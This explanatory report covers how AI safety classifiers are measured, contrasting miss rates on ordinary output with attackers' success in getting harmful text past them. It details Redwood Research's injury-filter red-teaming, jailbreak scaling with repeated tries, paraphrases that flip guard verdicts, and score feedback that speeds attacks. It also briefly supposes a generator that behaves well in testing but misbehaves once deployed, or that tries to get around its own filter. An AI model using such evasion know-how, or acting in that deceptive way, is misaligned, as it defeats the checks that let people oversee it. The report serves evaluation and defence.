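# Measuring a safety classifier twice: its miss rate on ordinary output and its failure rate under attack

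## What a safety classifier does and how it can miss

A safety classifier is a model that scores a message or an exchange for harm and blocks it when the score reaches a set threshold. AI companies run these classifiers beside their chatbots and coding agents to stop harmful material, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, from reaching users. Researchers also call them guardrail models, guards or filters. Every safety classifier lets some harmful material through, and testers can measure this in two ways. The first is to take a large sample of the system's ordinary output and count the harmful items the classifier misses. The second is to have someone try to defeat the classifier and record whether they succeed and how quickly. A classifier can do very well on the first test and still do badly on the second.

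### A chatbot with a screen

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot. A user types a question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer. Before the user sees it, a second model, the classifier, gives the answer a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that harm is more likely. The company has set a threshold of 0.5. If the answer scores 0.5 or more, the user gets a short refusal notice instead. Otherwise, the user sees the answer.

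Deployed systems vary this arrangement. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, the classifiers on several current Claude models can decline a request before the model has written anything, or stop an answer partway through. Depending on the policy area, the flagged request may then go to a less capable model. Stopping partway requires a running score. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score exceeds the threshold. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless alone but harmful beside the question. The running example here keeps to the simplest arrangement, with one classifier scoring finished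 answers against one threshold.

The classifier is rarely the only safeguard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the protections around one of the company's models, lists the model's own trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and later detection of misuse as separate layers. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of one such filter, each test prompt has one of four outcomes: the filter blocks the prompt, the generator refuses it, the filter blocks the generator's output, or the user gets an answer. A tester who counts only how many harmful prompts went unanswered wrongly attributes the generator's refusals to the classifier. In the running example, counting starts after the generator has responded, and a refusal counts as a harmless answer.

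Harmful text can also reach a user even when the classifier correctly flags it. Sharma and colleagues found a fault in their own test system that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the content.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

Suppose the company takes 100,000 of the chatbot's answers from normal use and has people label each one harmful or harmless, using a written definition and without seeing the classifier's verdict. Two labels and two verdicts give four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

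| | Classifier blocks | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer** | 98 (correct block) | 2 (miss, or false negative) | 100 |
| **Harmless answer** | 999 (false positive) | 98,901 (correct pass) | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 1,097 | 98,903 | 100,000 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes, here 2 out of 100, or 2%. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, uses the same definition. The ordinary miss rate is the false-negative rate on ordinary output, which is what the generator produces in normal use, when nobody is looking for the classifier's mistakes.

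The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier blocks, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. These errors affect people with legitimate questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal response. OpenAI warns users of Astra that its safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

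Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful before any filtering. In the example it is 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. It depends on the generator and the people using it, so a better classifier doesn't change it.

The threshold affects both the miss rate and the false positive rate. If the company lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3, the classifier blocks everything it blocked before and also whatever scored between 0.3 and 0.5, harmful or not. Misses can only fall and false positives can only rise, so a report that gives a miss rate needs to state the threshold too.

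How much a lower threshold would help depends on how the missed answers scored. Suppose that one of the two missed answers scored 0.48 and the other 0.02. A threshold of 0.45 would catch the first while blocking a modest number of additional harmless answers. Catching the second would require the company to block everything that scores 0.02 or above, which might be a large part of the chatbot's harmless output. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026), a study of classifiers that look for malicious instructions in text, measures how low the missed scores are with severity, the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks. The severity for these two answers is (0.52 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.75. A severity close to 1 means that the classifier scored its missed items near zero, so small adjustments to the threshold would catch almost none of them.

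### The same two misses over three denominators

Two harmful answers got past the classifier. To turn that count into a rate, people divide it by one of at least three totals, often without saying which.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses per harmful item | 2 / 100 | 2% | If the chatbot writes a harmful answer, how likely is the classifier to let it out? |
| Misses per item generated | 2 / 100,000 | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 | How many harmful answers will reach users for a given volume of traffic? |
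| Harmful items per item passed | 2 / 98,903 | 0.00202%, or about 1 in 49,450 | If a user has an answer on the screen, how likely is it to be harmful? |

In this report, "miss rate" means only misses per harmful item, which measures how the classifier performs on the material it exists to stop. An operator planning for incidents needs misses per item generated. With the same mix and a million answers a day, about 20 harmful answers would reach users each day. Harmful items per item passed describes what users see.

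Confusing these rates can lead a reader to a figure that is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In the example, the classifier has a 2% miss rate and about one in every 49,450 answers that users read is harmful, but someone who hears "a 2% miss rate" may think it is one in fifty. The opposite mistake makes the classifier look better than it is. A chatbot that wrote only one harmful answer in 50,000 would let through one in 50,000 with no filter at all, so that figure alone isn't evidence of a good filter.

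The three quantities are linked by simple formulas. Write *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then:

- misses per item generated = *p* × *m*
- harmful items per item passed = (*p* × *m*) / (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*))

With *p* = 0.001, *m* = 0.02 and *f* = 0.01, these give the figures in the table. The last two results are nearly equal because the classifier blocks only about 1% of all answers, so the number passed is close to the number generated. With a much stricter classifier, they would differ more. If it blocked half of the harmless answers and still missed two harmful ones, misses per item generated would stay at 1 in 50,000, but harmful items per item passed would rise to about 1 in 25,000. Users would receive the same number of harmful answers and fewer harmless ones.

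Prevalence has a larger effect. If the same classifier is used on a chatbot where 10% of answers are harmful, and both error rates stay the same, then 10,000 of every 100,000 answers are harmful and 200 of those get through. The miss rate is still 2%, but misses per item generated have risen from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500. Biswas makes the general point that the false-negative and false-positive rates at a fixed threshold do not depend on the proportion of attacks in the data, but the risk in deployment does. This holds when there are more harmful items of the same kind as before. If the new chatbot's harmful answers are also harder to recognise, the 2% no longer applies and the miss rate must be measured again.

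The denominators also require different data. A company that keeps and labels only the answers its users received can estimate the share of passed answers that are harmful, but not the miss rate, because its records lack the 98 harmful answers that the classifier blocked. To estimate the miss rate, it has to label a sample that includes blocked answers.

### Drawing samples and searching

Everything in the table came from drawing samples and counting. Nobody in the example was trying to get a harmful answer past the classifier, so the 2% is the chance that the classifier misses a harmful answer of the sort this chatbot produces in normal use.

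The second measurement is a search for failures. The company gives a tester a goal, some form of access to the system and a budget, and records whether the tester gets a harmful answer through. AI companies call this red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to try to make a system fail so that its failures are known before deployment. If ten testers get 20 hours each and six succeed, the estimated failure rate under attack is 60% for testers of that skill, with that access and an attack budget of 20 hours. An attack budget can also be a number of queries, a sum of money or an amount of computation. Giving the testers 200 hours, or hiring more skilled ones, would change the quantity being measured. A study can also report time instead of a probability. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports the average number of minutes contractors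 needed to find an example that fooled a classifier.

A classifier can have both the 2% miss rate and the 60% failure rate at the same threshold, because the 2% is a share of harmful answers and the 60% is a share of attackers. A tester counts as a success if a single attempt passes, even after hundreds have been blocked. Testers also choose each attempt, whereas a sample of ordinary output is drawn at random. The 60% doesn't depend on how often the chatbot writes something harmful in normal use, because the attacker supplies the harmful requests.

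A claim that a classifier is "99% effective" could refer to either of these measurements, or to neither. In the running example, 99% is the share of harmless answers that pass. It is also, to the nearest percent, the share of all answers that the classifier judges correctly (98,999 out of 100,000). That second figure would still round to 99% if the classifier caught only half of the harmful answers, because nearly all the answers in the sample are harmless. A classifier that passed everything would judge 99.9% of the answers correctly.

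Even when the percentage does refer to harmful items stopped, the reader has to know where the items came from. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The figure measures the model's own refusals on attack prompts that OpenAI selected. It doesn't estimate how often the model produces harmful output in ordinary use, or how likely a determined person would be to get around the safeguards given a week.

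Flag rates can be misread in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues report the share of live traffic that their classifier flags and, separately, how many serious failures testers found per thousand queries. A flag rate is the total of the "blocks" column divided by all items, which in the running example is 1,097 out of 100,000, or about 1.1%. A low flag rate means that the classifier blocks few harmless answers, but its miss rate could still be anything, even 100% if the few answers it flags are all harmless.

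## An injury filter measured both ways

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a classifier to filter a story-writing model's output and took both measurements on it. They counted its misses on ordinary output and paid people to get harmful sentences past it. Then they trained it on the attacks and measured again. The training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed but did not detectably change the number of misses on ordinary output.

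Ziegler and colleagues wanted to study systems that must avoid even a single catastrophic failure, and they chose injury to a fictional character as an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophe. People without special training could recognise such injuries, and a small model could do the task acceptably well.

### The task and the four classifiers

The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the team had trained further on fan fiction. It read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. The classifier scored the new sentence together with the three before it. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. If the classifier blocked every draw, the system left the continuation blank.

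A sentence counted as harmful if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing injury was worse than the earlier sentences suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a cut or a bruise. Illness and death also counted.

The classifier had 304 million parameters. The team trained the baseline version on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of a three-sentence prompt and its continuation. Three more versions followed, each trained on one further kind of attack data and on everything from the rounds before:

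- 1,492 snippets that people wrote without help, trying to describe an injury the classifier would pass
- 12,514 automatic paraphrases of such snippets, which the language model GPT-3 produced
- 4,904 snippets that people rewrote with the help of a software tool

For every attack snippet it added, the team removed an ordinary one at random, so all four classifiers were trained on the same number of snippets. Any difference between them therefore comes from the kind of data.

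The people who wrote attack snippets unaided believed that each one described an injury, but the labellers agreed in only 46% of cases. A study that relied on the attackers' own judgement would have counted about twice as many successful attacks.

Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold at a score of about 0.002 because they found that even such a low threshold hardly affected the quality of the stories. At that setting the classifiers blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could try again because a story can continue in many ways. They credited much of the filter's reliability to this freedom, and left open whether other tasks would allow such a strict threshold. A chatbot, for example, would be far less useful if it refused a quarter of legitimate questions.

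### Misses on ordinary stories

The team had favoured violent passages when choosing training data, but for the ordinary measurement it drew 100,033 new snippets without doing so. Two people labelled each snippet, and a third settled the 0.39% of cases in which they disagreed. The labellers found injuries in 2,447 continuations (2.4%).

| Classifier | Misses out of 2,447 | False-positive rate | Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs |
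|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 |
| With unaided attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 |
| With tool-assisted attacks added (final) | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 |

Two misses out of 2,447 is a miss rate of about 0.08% on ordinary output, and three is about 0.12%. Counts this small leave too much uncertainty to rank the four classifiers.

The last column shows how often the complete system, with its repeated draws, still produces an injury. Without a filter the rate would be about 2,400 per 100,000, so the baseline classifier cut it by a factor of about 800. The estimate gives more weight to prompts that lead to injuries much more often than others, so it differs from simply dividing misses by items passed, which for the baseline would give 2 out of roughly 72,700, or 2.75 per 100,000. Ziegler, the study's first author, explained the difference to Filan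 in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. After a prompt set in the middle of a sword fight, for example, the system might need 20 draws before the classifier accepts one, and every draw is another chance for a miss.

The nine misses in the table come from only four snippets. All four classifiers passed a remark that implied, very indirectly, that someone had once died. The first three also passed a mention of a dead character, the only one of the four snippets that the researchers judged clearly injurious. The final classifier blocked that snippet but passed one that the others had blocked, in which one character tells another that he "didn't look so good" last time. He might have been hurt, ill or drunk. The remaining snippet, which only the second classifier passed, was also ambiguous. The final classifier missed as many snippets as the baseline,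 but both of its misses were doubtful cases. A difference of one clear injury is too small to attribute to the training.

The team had meant to let labellers answer "Unsure", but a miscommunication with the labelling company removed that option from the test, so labellers had to choose yes or no. The published miss rate therefore covers everything they judged more likely an injury than not, with doubtful cases counted the same as clear descriptions of violence.

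The ordinary test also relied on a generator that the team had trained on only the first part of an archive sorted by file name. That part contained a great many stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When Filan raised the issue, Ziegler accepted that the test might cover only a particular kind of injury. A generator trained on the whole archive could have produced other kinds, and nobody measured how many of those the classifier would miss.

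### Minutes to a failure

For the attack measurement, contractors edited injurious snippets the generator had produced until a classifier passed them. They could change any of the text and saw the classifier's numerical score as they worked. Someone attacking a deployed filter from outside would often see only whether it had blocked the message.

Each day the team randomly assigned each contractor one of the four classifiers without saying which one. An attempt succeeded if the score fell below that classifier's working threshold and other people then confirmed that the snippet still described an injury. The team divided the total time spent by the number of confirmed successes. A smaller experiment compared the baseline and final classifiers with and without the rewriting tool.

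| Mean time per success (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Two versions of the abstract describe the bottom row differently. On the web page of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the study, Ziegler and colleagues described the increase without tools as a "tripling". In the paper, they reported a doubling in both conditions, gave the times of 20 and 44 minutes, and calculated a ratio of 2.2 with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5. The 2.2 is the figure to cite because the paper includes the measurements behind it, though a true tripling would also fall inside the interval.

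We can roughly convert these average times into failure rates under attack if we assume that successes arrive at a steady rate, which the team did not test. Under that assumption, a contractor with the tool and one hour would have about a 99% chance of breaking the baseline classifier and about a 90% chance of breaking the final one. Doubling the attacker's time is a real gain, but it offers little protection against someone who can spend an hour on the attack.

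The team estimated that finding one injury by randomly sampling the baseline's filtered output would require labelling about 30,000 snippets, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find a failure in 13 minutes, for about $8. But the contractor constructs that failure, possibly in words the generator would almost never choose, whereas random sampling would find one that the system produces in normal use.

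Ziegler and colleagues allowed such unlikely sentences on purpose. Restricting contractors to plausible output would have slowed them down, and the team expected that a powerful future AI system might try to get around its own filter. The attack times therefore measure how hard it is to fool the classifier when the attacker controls all the text it reads. Getting this generator to write the same sentence could be much harder.

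Ziegler told Filan that one reason to want both measurements is that a generator might behave well in testing but be disposed to cause harm later. It might misbehave only after some striking change shows that it is now in real use, and the attack test loosely stands in for that change. Or it might misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably see no failures, though some would eventually occur in a large deployment. The ordinary measurement addresses this second danger, but only down to the rates that its sample is large enough to reveal.

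The attack times also depend on who is attacking. In an informal trial that Ziegler and colleagues described, one contractor attacking an intermediate classifier succeeded every 20 minutes with the tool and once every three and a half hours without it, which suggested a tenfold advantage. In the later comparison, across several contractors, the tool cut the average time against the baseline only from 20 minutes to 13.

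### Trying one classifier's attacks on another

The timed attacks produced four collections of rewritten snippets, one for each classifier the contractors attacked. The team ran every classifier on every collection and calculated the share of injurious snippets it let through.

| Snippets collected against | Miss rate of the baseline classifier | Miss rate of the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline classifier | 100% by construction | Much lower |
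| Final classifier | Nearly as high as the final classifier's | 100% by construction |

The two entries of 100% follow from how the team collected the snippets. If a contractor tries 50 versions of a sentence against the final classifier and it blocks 49, the contractor can submit only the one that passed, and the 49 correct blocks never enter the collection. The final classifier therefore passes everything in the collection. Any classifier, excellent or terrible, would score 100% on examples collected against it this way, provided that someone had found at least one. Collecting them would take longer with an excellent classifier.

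In the other entries, the final classifier blocked most of the snippets that had fooled the baseline, so some of what it learned applied to attacks on the baseline. Snippets collected against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the final classifier's weaknesses had been there from the start, and that the training had fixed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

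But this doesn't show that the final classifier was hard to attack, because the snippets in the baseline's collection had been made to fool the baseline and nobody had adapted them to the new target. Contractors who attacked the final classifier directly still needed only 26 minutes to fool it. A developer who tested each new version only on old attacks would have seen a large improvement and missed how quickly people could find new ones.

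### The team's later correction

The contractors' successes against the final classifier were often mild. One researcher rated the severity of ten snippets per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and those that had fooled the later classifiers tended to score lower. The worst of the ten that fooled the baseline revealed that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier implied that someone's father was dead. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attack snippets, compared with 0.39% of the ordinary ones, which also suggests that many of the attack snippets were borderline under the definition.

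The team's own attacks showed that serious failures remained after training. In an appendix, Ziegler and colleagues described how one researcher, using the same tool, took about an hour to get a sentence past the classifier in which a character unambiguously dies. After publication, a member of the team produced a closely similar example in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below even the very strict threshold. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others.

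The team published the 40-minute example in a follow-up that was more pessimistic about the project. To check how well the classifier had learned its attack data, the team had also tested it on tool-assisted snippets held back from training. At a threshold of 0.5, it judged more than 99% of them harmless, although labellers had marked most snippets of this kind as injurious. Any protection the final classifier gave against such attacks came from small differences in score near the bottom of the scale, which mattered only because its threshold was so low. The researchers thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 attack examples.

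The researchers also suspected that much of the doubling in attack time came from the classifier learning to flag telltale signs of the contractors' rewrites, rather than getting better at recognising injuries in general. They had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool to collect training examples, and they thought more frequent updates would have forced the contractors to abandon their habits and write examples that looked like ordinary text. They offered this as informed speculation, and no experiment tested which explanation was right. If they were right, an attacker with a different style might have found the final classifier little harder to fool than the baseline.

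The researchers said that their first public post had been too positive and that they had added a notice to it. They said they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They didn't think the project proved that training against attacks fails, since better training choices might have produced a better result. Ziegler had already called the results "a little bit disappointing" in his interview with Filan.

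On ordinary output, training on attacks left the number of misses at two, which is so close to zero that the test had almost no room to show an improvement. If the training had halved the true miss rate, the expected count would have dropped from about two to about one, and chance could easily produce or hide a change of that size. Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where each one missed more snippets, and again found no meaningful difference. That makes a large effect on ordinary output less likely, in either direction, but does not rule out a modest one.

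These figures describe a small model from 2022 that filtered fan fiction, so they don't indicate the miss rate or attack time of a classifier in use today. Ziegler and his co-authors expected larger models to avoid many of the same failures, but doubted that size alone would change the basic situation. The experiment is still useful as evidence about how to test a classifier. Three rounds of training on attacks doubled robustness as measured by the timed attacks but made no measurable difference on the ordinary test, so a team that ran only one of the tests could have misjudged what the training achieved.

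## Why the two failure rates diverge

The baseline injury filter missed about 0.08% of the harmful sentences in ordinary stories, but a contractor with the rewriting tool could fool it in 13 minutes. Even when a filter's miss rate is very low, its failure rate under attack can be almost anything.

### Two definitions

Let *D* be the distribution of ordinary output, which gives the probability of each item the generator might produce in normal use. Let *H* be the set of harmful items and *M* the set of items the classifier passes. A miss belongs to both sets. With every probability under *D*:

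- ordinary miss rate = P(*M* given *H*) = P(*M* and *H*) / P(*H*)

For the failure rate under attack, let *T* be the effort an attacker spends before first reaching an item in both *H* and *M*. With the attack budget *b* in the same unit as *T*:

- *F*(*b*) = P(*T* ≤ *b*)

The randomness in *F* comes from who the attacker is and how the search happens to go. *F* is a curve that can only rise or stay level as the attacker's budget grows. If six of ten testers succeed within 20 hours each, the estimate for one point on that curve is *F*(20 hours) = 60%.

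The miss rate weights each item by how often the generator writes it. Suppose the classifier passes a harmful answer that the generator would write once in a trillion answers. That answer adds almost nothing to the miss rate, and no sample of practical size will contain it. But an attacker who knows how to make the generator write it can get it past the classifier on the first try. *F* depends on how long the attacker takes to reach the answer, not on how common the answer is in normal use.

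An output that the classifier would miss may still be hard to produce, because the generator may refuse to write it or nobody may think of the request that leads to it.

### The weakest search

The simplest attacker draws harmful items from the ordinary distribution, without skill or learning, until the classifier passes one. If each item gets through with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one miss in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

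| Harmful items tried | Miss rate of 0.08% | Miss rate of 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 33% |

At a miss rate of 0.08%, the attacker needs 1,250 tries on average. A script could make that many quickly if nothing limits the number of queries. Cutting the miss rate tenfold means this attacker needs ten times as many tries, which helps a great deal against a person typing by hand but much less against a script.

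The contractors in the injury study did far better than random redrawing. To make 1,250 tries in 13 minutes, a contractor would have needed to make one about every 0.6 seconds. They rewrote sentences by hand, so their tries must have had a much better chance than 0.08% of getting past the classifier.

### Misses cluster on a few inputs

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the tries are independent. In practice, some inputs are much weaker than others, so redrawing can be far less effective than it appears in the table.

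The same 0.08% miss rate can produce very different failure rates under attack if the misses are concentrated in a few requests. Suppose the classifier passes 80% of the harmful answers to one request in every thousand and blocks all harmful answers to the other 999. An attacker who picks one request at random and redraws its answer 5,000 times succeeds about 0.1% of the time, not the 98% that evenly spread misses would give, because the classifier blocks every harmful answer to almost any request the attacker might pick. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can try 5,000 different requests once each and succeed about 98% of the time. An attacker who already knows a weak request needs only one or two tries.

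Real attack data show a less extreme version of this pattern. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts to jailbreak several AI models on 159 harmful prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially with the number of attempts *k*, as the simple formula predicts. The success rate averaged over all prompts rose much more slowly. For most of the models it followed a power law, in which −log(average success rate) is roughly *a* × *k*^(−*b*) for constants *a* and *b* (this *b* is an exponent, not a budget). The average rose slowly because some prompts had tiny success rates and kept failing long after the easy ones had succeeded. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow the power law because every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there were no such prompts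 to keep the average down.

These attempts were against whole AI models, not classifiers on their own, but the arithmetic only requires that each item has its own chance of success. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned it into a forecasting method. They treat the chances as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of items on which at least one try succeeds is then about

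- 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many items have a chance close to zero, and the curve climbs slowly. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues used in a simulation. The average chance on a single try is about 9%. If every item had exactly that chance, 100 tries would succeed on more than 99.9% of them. With the spread, 100 tries succeed on about 74% and 1,000 tries on about 89%.

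A single-try rate can therefore rank two attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded less often than another on a single try but more often when each had 15 tries. They also used 100 tries per item to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, and reported an average error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction. The parameters behind these predictions must be refitted whenever the attack, model, judge or set of requests changes.

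Trying more inputs also turns up ones that are more likely to produce a harmful output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability *p*ᵢ of producing such an output. If a system answers *n* queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). Much of that risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the highest probability tends to rise as *n* grows. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Their method covers only attackers who don't adapt, whereas an attacker who has found the query most likely to work can stop sampling and repeat it.

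### Feedback guides the search

Feedback has the opposite effect, making attacks much faster than redrawing. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened will need about 5,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are always enough. The share of combinations that open the lock is the same in both cases, but the clicks let the person tell when a guess is partly right.

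An attacker who sees a classifier's score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 after a change knows that the change helped, even though the classifier blocked both versions. The contractors in the injury study had this kind of feedback. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "passed" learns less from each attempt, though any success shows where to look next.

Clustered misses help an attacker who can move towards a weak spot, even though they defeat blind redrawing on a random request. After finding one miss, the attacker can use the remaining attempts nearby, where other misses are more likely.

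### Training covers common phrasings

Training usually reduces a classifier's average error over a set of examples. Common wordings affect that average much more than rare ones, and wordings missing from the examples don't affect it at all. The classifier may still handle an unfamiliar wording correctly, but training hasn't tested whether it does. An ordinary test sample drawn from the same source lacks the same wordings, so it can't show how the classifier handles them.

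*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 prompts written for the study. The guard with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points.

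Besides being older, the published set contained roughly 500 harmless prompts, against 10 in the new set, and letting a harmless prompt through raises a guard's score. But even on harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard's detection rate must have fallen from above 80% to below 40%. Young suspects that the guards had seen the published prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, and with a single author and 145 prompts, the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, good scores on familiar prompts did not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which an attacker is free to use.

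### Many wordings of the same harm

A classifier that responds partly to surface style will score different wordings of the same harmful idea differently. There can be thousands of such wordings, and an attacker needs only one that the classifier passes.

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether paraphrasing a response could change the verdicts of six open guard models. They had a language model paraphrase each response and discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning, then checked whether any of the remaining paraphrases moved the guard's score across the 0.5 threshold. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the responses confidently scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that was scored as safe. Paraphrasing rarely had the opposite effect, changing the verdict for fewer than 1% of the responses confidently scored as safe.

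Several of the rates for unsafe responses are round numbers such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which small groups tend to produce, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The automatic check on meaning could also have let through some paraphrases that were no longer harmful. But the paraphrasing model produced these flips through normal rephrasing, with no goal of fooling the guards and no feedback from them.

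Suppose each rewording of a harmful answer has a 5% chance of passing the classifier, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 20 rewordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, while a test that samples one wording of each answer would give a miss rate of 5%.

Training can reduce this weakness. When Pinneri and Louizos trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, the average flip rate fell for every guard, in one case from 35% to 6.5%. The improvement carried over only partly to styles not included in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. On those styles, the larger Llama Guard model still flipped on 37% of the responses it had confidently scored as unsafe, down from 58%.

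### Errors that are rare but close to most inputs

When inputs have many dimensions, a classifier's errors can be extremely rare and still be close to typical inputs, so an attacker who starts from a typical input may need to change it only slightly to cause an error. The evidence comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs someone has chosen to make a classifier fail, often by slightly changing an input it handles well.

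In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to determine which sphere the point is on. They trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it made no errors when tested on 20 million new ones.

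They then searched for errors from random starting points, moving only along the sphere so that the correct answer never changed. The errors they found were an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Testing the network on random samples would have found no errors, even though there was one close to a typical starting point.

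The two rates diverge because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. On an ordinary globe, a fair amount of the surface is near the poles. In 500 dimensions, almost all of it lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. A cap around the north pole that covers even 1% of the surface therefore has to reach almost down to the equator, where it is close to most other points. Gilmer and colleagues build on a 1977 theorem by Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman, which shows that, for a given share of errors, a cap keeps the errors farthest from a typical point.

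From that theorem they derive a limit. For a classifier with accuracy *p* on a sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

- Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability *p*. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions this gives 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. With one error in ten million it gives 5.20 / 22.4, or about 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only a little more than doubles the distance. In this setting, a reduction that looks enormous in an ordinary test barely moves the errors away from someone searching for them.

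Another experiment in the same paper shows how training can produce such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started a simpler network with settings at which it made no errors anywhere, then continued training it. Its average loss, which training minimises, kept falling, but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar argument to image classifiers. The researchers added random noise of standard deviation σ to every number in an image and measured the share μ of noisy copies that the classifier got wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a small colour image,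 which has 3,072 numbers, is about 5.54 from the original. The noise therefore moves the image more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error, but causes an error only 1% of the time because it rarely moves the image far enough in the right direction.

Real neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found errors at roughly the distances the formula predicts. They also applied a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. For any classifier with error rate μ below one half on noisy copies, at least half of those copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier that sometimes fails under random noise must therefore have errors close to at least half of the noisy images.

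It is unclear how far this applies to a safety classifier. Even for images, the sphere theorem may not be the main cause of adversarial examples. For a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images yet lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the images allowed errors to be much farther away, so something about the network or its training must have brought them close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

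There are further objections to applying these theorems to text. Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by 0.1, and replacing one word can remove the harm altogether. The distances in the theorems have no obvious counterpart in text. Attackers also have no reason to stay close to a starting point. They can discard a draft and write something different, as long as it still does what they want. This freedom makes their task easier, but a theorem about nearby errors doesn't cover it.

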